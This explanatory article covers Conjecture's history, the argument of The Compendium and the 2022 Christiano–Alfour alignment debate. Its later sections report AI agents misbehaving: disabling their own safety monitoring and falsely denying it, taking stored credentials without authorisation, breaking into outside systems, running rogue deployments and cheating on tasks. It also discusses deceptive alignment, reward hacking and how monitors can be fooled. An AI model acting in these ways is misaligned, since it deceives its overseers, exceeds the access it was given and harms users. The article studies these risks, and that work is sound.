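# Conjecture, cognitive emulation and the campaign against superintelligence

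## Conjecture and its changes of direction, 2021 to 2026

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. For its first year the company studied the kind of AI the leading laboratories were already building. In February 2023 it turned to cognitive emulation, a proposal for a different kind of AI, built from understandable parts that reproduce human reasoning and stay within human-like abilities. Its leaders also put a growing share of their effort into public campaigning. In March 2026 Leahy, the chief executive, announced that Conjecture was winding down, and joined the campaigning nonprofit ControlAI.

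### Language models, agents and superintelligence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training program adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the network can write fluent prose, translate and produce working code. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, none of them chosen by hand. Developers therefore know how they trained a model and can measure what it does, but they cannot tell from the parameters how it does it. Researchers in the field of interpretability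 are trying to work this out.

On its own, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, in which the model writes a command, a computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next command. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date the rise of such agents to 2025 and name Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which came to automate programming tasks that take hours. A general agent pursues goals over many steps across a wide range of tasks. Alignment matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, since an agent with the wrong goal acts on it. Researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment concerns whether the developers trained the system towards the right objective, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained network pursues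 that objective or another that happened to score well in training.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) include economic, scientific and military ability in their definition in *The Problem*. They expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, and cite the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the precedent is at most suggestive for science or politics, but it explains why people who worry about superintelligence do not expect progress to stop at human-level AI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its campaign, proposes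 prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy entered the field by copying language models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but at first held back the full version. Leahy, then a student, built a setup in his dormitory room to train a similar model, and delayed releasing the result when others raised safety concerns. In July 2020 he started EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao on Discord, a chat service. Its volunteers wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 whose parameters OpenAI did not release.

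They began with the training text, and in December 2020 released the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection. Microsoft and others later used it to train their own models. GPT-Neo followed in March 2021 with up to 2.7 billion parameters, GPT-J in June with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX in February 2022 with 20 billion. At its release, GPT-J was the largest open model of the GPT-3 type. Google supplied computing power at the start, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied more later.

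Part of the case for giving these models away was safety, because some alignment research requires access to the inside of a large trained model, and few people outside the big companies had one. Several safety researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, warned Leahy privately that an open collective would be hard to control. They had a point, since Emad Mostaque recruited much of the first team of Stability AI, a company that trains and releases large models, from EleutherAI's Discord server. In February 2023 Mostaque said EleutherAI had more or less split in two, with the people who worked on capabilities at Stability and those who worked on alignment at Conjecture. EleutherAI itself continued, and became a nonprofit research institute under other leaders early that year.

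Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI. Alfour, the only founder who did not, had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

Accounts of Conjecture's founding differ by a few months because they date it from different events. Some date it from the first team, of about four people, in late 2021. The company dated it from March 2022, when it had three founders and five early employees. The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, also gives 2022. Conjecture launched publicly on 8 April 2022.

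### The research programme of 2022

In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) accepted the mainstream view of where AI was going. Its founders thought AGI might come soon. They also believed the scaling hypothesis, the view that bigger networks with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities, and thought the first AGI would probably be built with existing machine-learning methods. Conjecture therefore aimed to align systems built with those methods, which the field calls prosaic alignment. Leahy wanted many research teams to try ideas as different from one another as possible, because he thought the problem was hard, time was short and any single idea was unlikely to work.

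Of Conjecture's bets, the essay *Simulators* drew the most attention. Two researchers wrote it under the shared pseudonym janus. Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 poorly fits alignment theorists' usual picture of an advanced AI as an agent with a goal. Training rewards the network for continuing a text as its source would have, so the network learns to imitate whatever process might have produced the text. It continues a doctor's letter as a doctor would, and a swindler's letter by trying to swindle. Janus called the network the simulator and the characters it imitates simulacra. Simulacra can have aims and can lie, but the simulator favours none of them, much as the laws of physics favour none of the things that happen under them. On this account, it is more useful to ask which characters a prompt will bring out, and whether any are dangerous, than to ask what the model wants.

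The essay's argument about what training ought to produce gave newcomers a usable way of thinking. But it offered little experimental evidence, and some of its bolder suggestions about what a very capable simulator could do went well beyond what anyone had tested. A follow-up attributed "mode collapse", in which a model's answers lose their variety, to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Conjecture then had to add a correction, because OpenAI had not used that method on the model in question.

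The interpretability team worked on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed describing networks by regions called polytopes instead. In many networks, each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A polytope is a flat-sided region of the input space in which every input switches on the same set of neurons. Inside polytope *p*, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, *f(x) = A<sub>p</sub>x + b<sub>p</sub>*, and the matrix *A<sub>p</sub>* and vector *b<sub>p</sub>* change only when the input crosses a boundary. The team reported less polysemanticity when it described the network by polytopes rather than neurons. But a large network has an enormous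 number of polytopes, and the team had no procedure for turning them into an explanation of what the network does.

In December 2022 Sharkey and colleagues published interim results on another tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has stayed in use longer. This small second network takes a vector *x* of the first network's internal activity and approximates it as *Df*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *f* is a list of weights, most of them zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *Df*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance. Researchers hope that each direction will then represent one concept, even where each neuron mixes several. A former staff member recalls in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) having "helped start the SAE boom" at Conjecture. That is a participant's judgement,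 but it fits the order of events, since Anthropic and other large laboratories took up the method from 2023.

Adam Shimi, previously an independent researcher, worked on the history and philosophy of alignment and ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas. Five people took part in its only cohort. Most said they benefited mainly from immersion in the field and a better grasp of why alignment is hard, though this was not Refine's purpose.

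### The infohazard policy

An infohazard is true information that does harm if it spreads. Leahy worried that alignment research could produce one by accident. For example, someone might adjust a network to make it easier to interpret and find that it now learns five times as efficiently. Publishing the trick would speed everyone up. Conjecture therefore kept its research private by default and reviewed each piece of work before release. Leahy likened this to wearing a seatbelt, and expected to publish most of the interpretability work in the end. He also did not want employees to lose anything by keeping their work secret. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind had asked to hold back the Chinchilla paper, an influential 2022 study of how to train language models efficiently, and had met strong resistance from colleagues.

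The policy required all employees to keep projects separate, so staff might not know what a neighbouring team was doing or even that its project existed. It made Leahy, the chief executive, the coordinator with access to everything. This limits leaks, but because only Leahy had a full view of the company's research, everyone else was less able to notice a strategic mistake or judge whether the company was itself adding to the danger.

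Conjecture published the policy partly hoping that others would copy it. By November 2022 no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, though Conjecture knew of one that had done so privately. The founders of Orthogonal, a small alignment group, later called the policy "a sensible precedent" in their announcement, *Orthogonal*.

### The eight-month retrospective

On 23 November 2022 Conjecture (2022) published a retrospective on its first eight months. The company concluded that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment. It called the practical use of the polytope work "negligible". *Simulators* had been popular, but experienced researchers with their own intuitions about such models had not found it helpful. The philosophical work had identified the hard problem without making progress on it. Refine had fallen short of its goal, and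 the company would not run it again in the foreseeable future.

The leaders put much of this down to how they had worked. They had spent months on single long outputs when they would have learned more from short experiments, and had polished their posts too much, both to avoid embarrassment and to impress funders. Senior people had spent time courting the established funders of alignment research, and for a few months this had also shifted the research towards what those funders would find easy to understand. The leaders now thought they should have built products and sought venture capital earlier. Some outside researchers disagreed that the posts were too polished, and found many of them hard to follow and even harder to evaluate.

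Conjecture reached these verdicts by asking whether its work had made an AI catastrophe less likely, a test that almost any eight months of research by a new team would fail. The retrospective also came too early to count the sparse autoencoder results. Its candour still won some credit. Commenting on the version that Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, Ben Pace welcomed the distinction they drew between having shipped things they liked and having made progress.

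Two changes announced in the retrospective shaped what came next. Conjecture would drop its broad portfolio and concentrate on one unifying agenda, because it could not pursue many bets at once. It had also changed its mind about coordinating with other organisations, which the founders had at first dismissed as intractable. In December 2022 Alfour debated their main disagreements with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Leahy did the same with Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

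### The turn to cognitive emulation

Conjecture published its unifying agenda, *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*, on 25 February 2023. LessWrong's list of the company's posts, *Conjecture (org)*, credits it to Leahy and Alfour. The proposal replaced the founding aim of aligning AGI directly with that of building systems whose abilities people could bound in advance. The founders were no less worried about AGI, but they had stopped expecting anyone to learn to align the mainstream kind in time.

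Many of the first programme's researchers left around the time of this change. The two researchers behind janus had gone by the end of 2022, before the proposal came out. Many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after it. The timing links these later departures to the new agenda, but does not establish why any individual left. Conjecture still had at least 22 employees in 2023, but it had to carry out a more ambitious plan without the people who had written its best-received essay and led the work on its most influential technical result.

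### Chronology

- **July 2020:** Leahy, Black and Gao start EleutherAI.
- **Late 2021:** The first small Conjecture team begins work.
- **March 2022:** Conjecture forms, by the company's own dating. The public launch follows on 8 April.
- **23 November 2022:** The company publishes its eight-month retrospective.
- **25 February 2023:** Leahy and Alfour publish the cognitive emulation proposal.
- **October 2023:** Leahy works with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI development, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit in Britain.
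- **October 2024:** Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Shimi publish *The Compendium*, an online document that argues that AI threatens human extinction.
- **2 December 2024:** Conjecture publishes a roadmap for "cognitive software", its later name for the approach.
- **March 2026:** Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close and joins ControlAI, where his profile, ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, gives his post as US Executive Director.

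## Whether general agents can be aligned in time

Conjecture took up cognitive emulation because its founders no longer expected anyone to align general agents before a dangerous one existed. They did not give their full reasons until October 2024, when Leahy, Alfour and colleagues published *The Compendium*. *The Compendium* argues that companies are racing to build AI that can outsmart people, and that no one knows how to keep control of it. When they announced it, they acknowledged that most of the individual points were already familiar. They wanted the whole argument in one place, and they asked readers to dispute it.

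### The argument in The Compendium

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems; they do not write them.
2. No science of intelligence tells developers in advance what a training run will produce.
3. Alignment is a vast problem, and people have done little of the work.
4. Companies are racing towards AGI for ideological reasons and will not wait for that work.
5. AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence, which people could not control.

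Developers grow a network in the sense that a training program sets its parameters and no one decides what each one is for. A programmer can look for the faulty line when ordinary software fails, but when a language model fails, its developers usually train it some more and test whether the failure still occurs. They cannot easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the network to behave in the cases they tested. Leahy spent about twenty minutes on this point in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). Few researchers dispute it, but by itself it does not show that AI is dangerous. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and they managed because they had many generations in which to correct mistakes and a badly bred dog could do only limited harm.

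The argument depends more on the lack of a science of intelligence. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error at predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power. But they have no comparable theory of which abilities will appear at a given size, or of what the network will tend to do with them. If developers cannot predict what training will produce, they cannot show beforehand that a new system will be safe. They have to test it after training it, and their tests cover only the situations they thought of.

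The argument that alignment will take a long time rests partly on the size of the problem. In the summary of *The Compendium*, Leahy and his co-authors estimate that solving it will cost billions or trillions of dollars and require Nobel-worthy discoveries, as well as advances in fields that science has struggled to explain. In 2022, Alfour had named psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples of such fields, where people struggle to break large concepts into parts small enough to measure. He considered "intelligence", "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's readiness to let people correct it) still far too big. People had also done little work on the problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counts roughly seven researchers on OpenAI's team for supervising systems more capable than people, at a time when the company had about 400 employees.

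The race to build AGI affects how much time there is to align it. Leahy and his co-authors say that the companies in the race are ideologically motivated and backed by Big Tech, and that governments are being drawn in. The motive matters because a company that wanted only profit would slow down if lawsuits or nervous customers made speed expensive, while leaders who believe that AGI will transform the world, and that they should be the ones to build it, have a reason to continue at a loss.

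The claim that being late would be fatal depends on the expected jump from AGI to superintelligence. Without that jump, a company that released a badly aligned agent would have an accident, learn from it and fix the product, as engineers do with most new technology. Leahy and his co-authors compare what superintelligence would do to humans with what humans have done to other species, mostly through indifference. Readers who expect slower progress after AGI can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion about extinction.

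### Impossible or too late

"Nobody can align superintelligence" can mean that no method will ever exist, or that people won't be able to reliably align a system more capable than themselves before someone builds one. The argument in *The Compendium* needs only the second claim, and its authors go no further. They estimate the cost of the work, which would make no sense for an impossible task, and write that they "suspect" there is not enough time.

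The claim that alignment is impossible and the claim that it will come too late call for different policies. If alignment were impossible, a pause would only postpone the disaster, and only a permanent ban would prevent it. If alignment is possible but running late, a pause, more researchers or better methods could each allow it to be solved in time. The second claim is also easier to test, because it depends on how fast AI capabilities and alignment research are advancing, and people can observe both.

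Conjecture has described a consensus among AI safety researchers that no known technique makes superintelligent systems safe. This shows that *T*<sub>align</sub> has not yet arrived, but someone could accept it and still expect the techniques to come in time. *How hard a problem is alignment* treats difficulty and timing separately. It first places the difficulty of alignment on a scale devised by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. One mark on that scale is the work of making steam engines safe; for quite a while they were effective but often exploded. The paper then asks whether the work on alignment will be finished in time and answers "Very likely not", based on its author's view of how soon powerful AI will come.

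The two dates may also depend on each other. If AI systems do much of the alignment research, the same progress brings both *T*<sub>build</sub> and *T*<sub>align</sub> closer, and most of the useful work might happen shortly before the dangerous systems arrive. Those who think alignment can succeed rely heavily on this possibility, which Alfour distrusted.

### The case for working step by step

Christiano argued the optimistic side against Alfour in a written debate on 11 December 2022, lightly moderated by Andrea Miotti, now head of ControlAI. Conjecture published it as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. Christiano thought researchers could find out what goes wrong by studying systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, then apply the remedies to later systems, though he did not think alignment was easy or success assured.

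Christiano mainly had reward hacking and deceptive alignment in mind. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training because this serves some other long-term goal, which it pursues once it can get away with it. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance. He put the chance that they could do the same for deceptive alignment above 50%, provided that the problem arises at all.

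One experiment he proposed gives an AI system a deliberately weak overseer. The system can try to cheat, and at first the overseer catches and corrects it. A more capable version might be able to disable the overseer. Researchers would check whether successive versions behave well until they can benefit from disabling the overseer, then disable it without any earlier failed attempts. That result would show a motive for takeover in a setting where takeover is harmless, and where researchers could also test remedies.

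Christiano also thought many alignment methods depend on things researchers can test. If a plan depends on understanding the inside of a model, researchers can try to reach that kind of understanding in today's models. Another plan might depend on a model being unable to tell a test from real use, which researchers can measure. He advised choosing methods that have no particular reason to fail just when systems become dangerous.

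People will eventually have to judge plans too complicated for them to follow, and Christiano wanted AI to help them. In the simple version he gave Alfour, one network is both planner and supervisor. As a planner, it proposes actions and earns a reward based on how a person rates their likely consequences. As a supervisor, it answers that person's questions about the consequences and earns a score based on how accurate the person judges the answers to be. For example, the person might ask what will happen to the temperature of a room if someone switches on a machine, and the network might answer that there is a 30% chance it falls and a 70% chance it stays the same.

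The planner and the supervisor learn from the same data, including whatever the planner discovers with its tools. Suppose the planner proposes using a tool in a way that would help it disempower people and help with little else. The supervisor can point this out before the planner acts, and the person rating the plan gives it a low rating. Training then favours a network that proposes plans people would approve of on reflection.

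Christiano asked only that the supervisor's answers be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs. The scheme fails if the planner has worked out that a plan would harm people but the supervisor does not report it, which is the case Christiano himself worked on. It also fails if the network is deceptively aligned and gives good answers only until it no longer needs to.

In Christiano's version of the step-by-step view, people and AI systems share the work at every stage, and each stage has to go well enough for the next to begin. The view does not depend on a single AI solving everything. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes that cruder plan, in which a company builds an AI that is superhuman at AI research, has it solve alignment, and then releases a safe AGI. The essay predicts that AI will do a growing share of safety research but rejects the plan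 as stated.

### Where Christiano and Alfour part

Alfour first argued that the AI supervisor could fail. In his example, people and the supervisor can judge plans that reach one day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something harmful on that scale. The people and the supervisor approve it because they have never had to judge anything like it. Christiano did not reject this scenario, but he asked how the planner had learned to look years ahead. If it learned by reasoning or by practising on shorter plans, a supervisor trained on the same data could learn the same way.

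Alfour suggested that the planner might pick up new skills from the world. It might search the internet for ways to teach itself, try nine that fail and find a tenth that works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see those results too. Christiano's argument was stronger on this narrower point, because Alfour offered no mechanism that would improve the planner but not the supervisor.

Alfour then raised the objection that both of them came to treat as the main one. He expected that the system doing the predicting, acting and learning would grow to include more than the network. An agent writes notes, uses tools, runs other programs and reacts to what they return. After a while, much of the thinking may happen across this larger system, which may drift towards goals that no one chose, even if the network at its centre is well aligned. Alfour compared this to the effect of language,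 writing and markets on humans, who now pursue many things that evolution never selected for.

Christiano conceded that a network with even a pencil and paper could in principle do kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the network alone, and that such a system could disempower everyone without any representation of that fact inside the network. He also agreed that training on human ratings, training against hostile inputs and interpretability would not help much with this danger.

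However, he called the argument "buck-passing" because it attributes the difficulty of aligning one AI system to the next system that it will build or become part of, and at some point someone has to explain why that next system is hard to align. He also expected AI systems to be better than people at dealing with drift by the time it became severe, because they would probably outnumber people and have far more direct evidence. He thought people's job was to align the first systems that can take over the work. He compared this to the position of people before the invention of writing, who could not have solved its problems in advance and would have done best to leave their descendants in a good position.

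Alfour therefore expects the larger system to change faster than anyone, human or AI, can keep it on course, while Christiano expects the AI systems' ability to correct the drift to grow along with it. Christiano told Alfour that "it's faster" was not enough, because both the problem and the solution would speed up, and that Alfour needed a reason why one would grow faster than the other. Alfour agreed, but they ran out of time before he could give one. Christiano's reply is also incomplete, because AI systems will correct the drift only if they are already trying to, and getting them to try is a large part of alignment. Earlier in the discussion, Christiano had suggested training them to spend part of their time on alignment, perhaps a tenth. Alfour replied that he did not know how to order the tasks so that the systems did this work before they became dangerous, and Christiano did not answer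 that point.

Leahy and Shah disagreed on a related point in their debate that month, *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. Leahy expected sudden jumps in which abilities would rise fast and behaviour would move far from what developers had aimed for. If he is right, developers can learn little about the next generation of systems from experience with the current one.

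Christiano and Alfour also made forecasts about companies and about warning signs, and people can now compare some of these with events.

| Subject | Christiano, 2022 | Alfour, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total investment that goes to alignment | 5–50%, depending on how severe the risk looks | 1–5%, and hard to tell from public relations |
| Delay out of concern | 3–6 months if the risk is significant but subtle; 1–2 years in his median bad case | Agreed, largely because the leading companies were already worried |
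| Real-world warnings | Some high-profile failures, though probably no failed takeovers | No serious attempt until an AI system is likely to succeed |
| Effect of laboratory warnings | Good enough evidence to persuade the leading companies | People will dismiss them because they come from a laboratory |

### How far developers can vouch for current agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed argument that its systems are safe enough. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages and notes that automated research and biological or chemical weapons are each treated separately.

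Anthropic doubts hidden misalignment partly because of its experience with earlier Claude models. This reasoning follows the step-by-step view, in which each model that turns out well is evidence about the next. Anthropic also acknowledges the weakness Leahy would point to, which is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It adds that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

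METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

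This was a light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking their work. A deeper investigation could still change the verdict in either direction.

The review supports the premise that no science predicts what training will produce. If a company cannot confidently rule out misalignment by examining a finished model, it cannot rule it out before training. But Jurkovic and colleagues did not find that Claude was dangerously misaligned, and the step-by-step view allows for a period in which models are safe because they are weak. That view depends on the evidence for alignment becoming strong enough to replace weakness as the reason for confidence, which had not happened at Anthropic by July 2026.

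Anthropic's own risk ratings rose over the same period. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support the old rating. One step on a verbal scale is weak evidence, but it is consistent with models' abilities growing faster than developers' ability to show that the models are safe.

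METR had already found the same mixture of loose control and limited ability in a wider exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the agents they use internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which an agent runs without permission and pursues its own ends, such as more computing power. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic, found agents with very broad permissions, cloud jobs that no one monitored, and monitoring models that an agent could easily trick. He also found the models "comically bad" at key steps, so they could not yet do serious damage. Alfour could take this as evidence that the companies had built little protection. Christiano could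 reply that deliberate testing had produced the kind of warning he wanted while the systems were still harmless.

### What misbehaving agents reveal

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, but the Australian government only heard of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought excessive persistence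 might be a harmless explanation, but that the company had not found an explanation it considered satisfactory.

A smaller case shows how such behaviour can arise. A user asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running on a remote machine. When the job could not read its files, the model searched hidden folders on the user's own computer for stored login credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised any of this. The model did its assigned task but ignored a limit that most human employees would have respected, and nothing in the case suggests a plan to take power.

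Claude models have behaved in similar ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

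The setting makes these incidents weaker evidence than a break-in during an ordinary office task would be. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed two alignment problems as well as the configuration and poor operational security. These were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, both of which it had described in the documentation of earlier models. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

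These cases bear on the premise that developers grow their systems. No one at OpenAI or Anthropic instructed the systems to borrow credentials or break into strangers' computers. Training rewarded finishing tasks, and the systems acquired a readiness to overstep along with the ability to finish them. Anthropic knew of this tendency and released new models before eliminating it, which counts against the hope that each generation will inherit remedies from the last. On the other hand, the problem came to light in systems that did limited harm, and the step-by-step method needs such discoveries to start.

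Alfour's forecast that an AI system would attempt nothing serious until it was likely to succeed has fared less well so far. Agents have broken rules clumsily, and people have caught them, but he was speaking of attempts to seize power, and none of these incidents was one. In the 2022 discussion he went further and said he would be "very surprised" if someone built a generalist agent that could learn new things and act in the real world, and nobody pushed it into runaway self-improvement and catastrophe. Agents now act in the real world for hours at a time, and there has been no catastrophe. He could answer that they do not yet learn in the lasting way he meant, since their parameters usually stay fixed between training runs. That would protect the forecast, but he would still need to say which future agent would count.

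### Using AI to watch AI

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of Claude's activity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, and nothing else as severe. No human team could have read so much, and the result favours the view that AI can help people supervise AI.

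The search does not yield a meaningful failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything. It also relied on a Claude model to judge Claude models. If a model and its reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer will miss the model's mistakes there, however large the search. An earlier, smaller scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because the AI-run search for relevant material failed to find one set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic came across that set only while assembling files for METR.

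People disagree about how much models hide their misconduct. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one reader argued that current systems do not take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, generally admit them when asked, and do not secretly steer money or influence towards causes they favour. Another reader cited the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview as a counterexample. A third pointed out that two well-known cases of models gaming their own training came from experiments that made this unusually easy. The OpenAI agent that denied weakening its monitoring is now evidence against the first reader's view. METR warned in early October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of trying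 to defeat it.

Alfour had raised a related danger in 2022. If researchers find the internal signs of a bad behaviour and train the model until the signs disappear, the model may learn to represent the same behaviour in a way that their tools cannot read, instead of learning to behave better. Christiano thought it more likely than not that companies would avoid such training, and that researchers could study its effects early in any case.

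Companies now depend on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, a cruder way to inspect the model than the one Alfour discussed. If the scoring process in training has access to that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows how it reached its decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among Anthropic's lapses that it exposed this reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Christiano's forecast about what companies would avoid therefore looks too optimistic in this related case. His other point still holds, because researchers can compare models trained with and without that pressure and measure how much it degrades the reasoning.

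The more ambitious hope is that AI will fix alignment problems as well as find them. Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) summarises a test in which Claude fixed all ten failures and tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate alignment work to AI. But even this low cheating rate is a reason for caution about research where no one already knows the right answer, because false results are much harder to spot there.

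### Whether the time is running out

How much AI speeds up its own development matters to both sides, since it could change *T*<sub>build</sub> and *T*<sub>align</sub> at the same time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

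METR had unusually good access for this work, including extensive data that Anthropic has not made public, so readers cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain. The finding supports Conjecture's sense that time is short. But Alfour's argument depends on capabilities research having sped up more than safety research, which the finding does not show.

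Effort on alignment has grown since OpenAI's team of seven. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents. The premise that little work has been done is therefore weaker in absolute terms than when Conjecture started. But $71 million is a small fraction of even one billion, and *The Compendium* puts the size of the problem at billions or trillions of dollars. Whether the premise has also weakened relative to the size of the problem is hard to judge from so broad an estimate.

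Events since 2024 support the prediction that companies would keep racing, but they give less support to Conjecture's explanation for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds the technology responsibly can raise standards for the whole industry, and that it has far more influence at the frontier than behind it. This is a conviction about how to make AI go well, so in one sense it fits the charge of ideology. But it is also a response to competition that a company with no ideology would face too.

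Amodei was answering the critic Nathan Calvin, who had listed signs that Anthropic puts speed first. One was the new version of its safety policy, which drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. In response, Amodei listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including a delay to its Mythos model and strong filters against biological misuse.

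Both men's forecasts about warnings were partly right. The leading companies took the incidents more seriously than Alfour expected people to take evidence from the laboratory. They published cases and searched their records, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But only one model was delayed, which is far less than the delay of a year or two that Christiano expected in his median bad case. He had named this outcome as one of his main fears, in which researchers demonstrate the danger and people are broadly aware of it, but the world pauses only briefly because the danger is hard to fix or measure.

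### What would change either side's mind

If outside reviewers with full access to a model capable of serious damage judged it safe because of what they had learned about its aims, and a more capable successor then behaved as they had predicted, Leahy and Alfour would have to give up the premise that no one can foresee what training will produce. The evidence would be stronger if developers had written down the predictions before training began. Another year without a catastrophe would do little to settle the question, because both sides expect weak systems to be safe.

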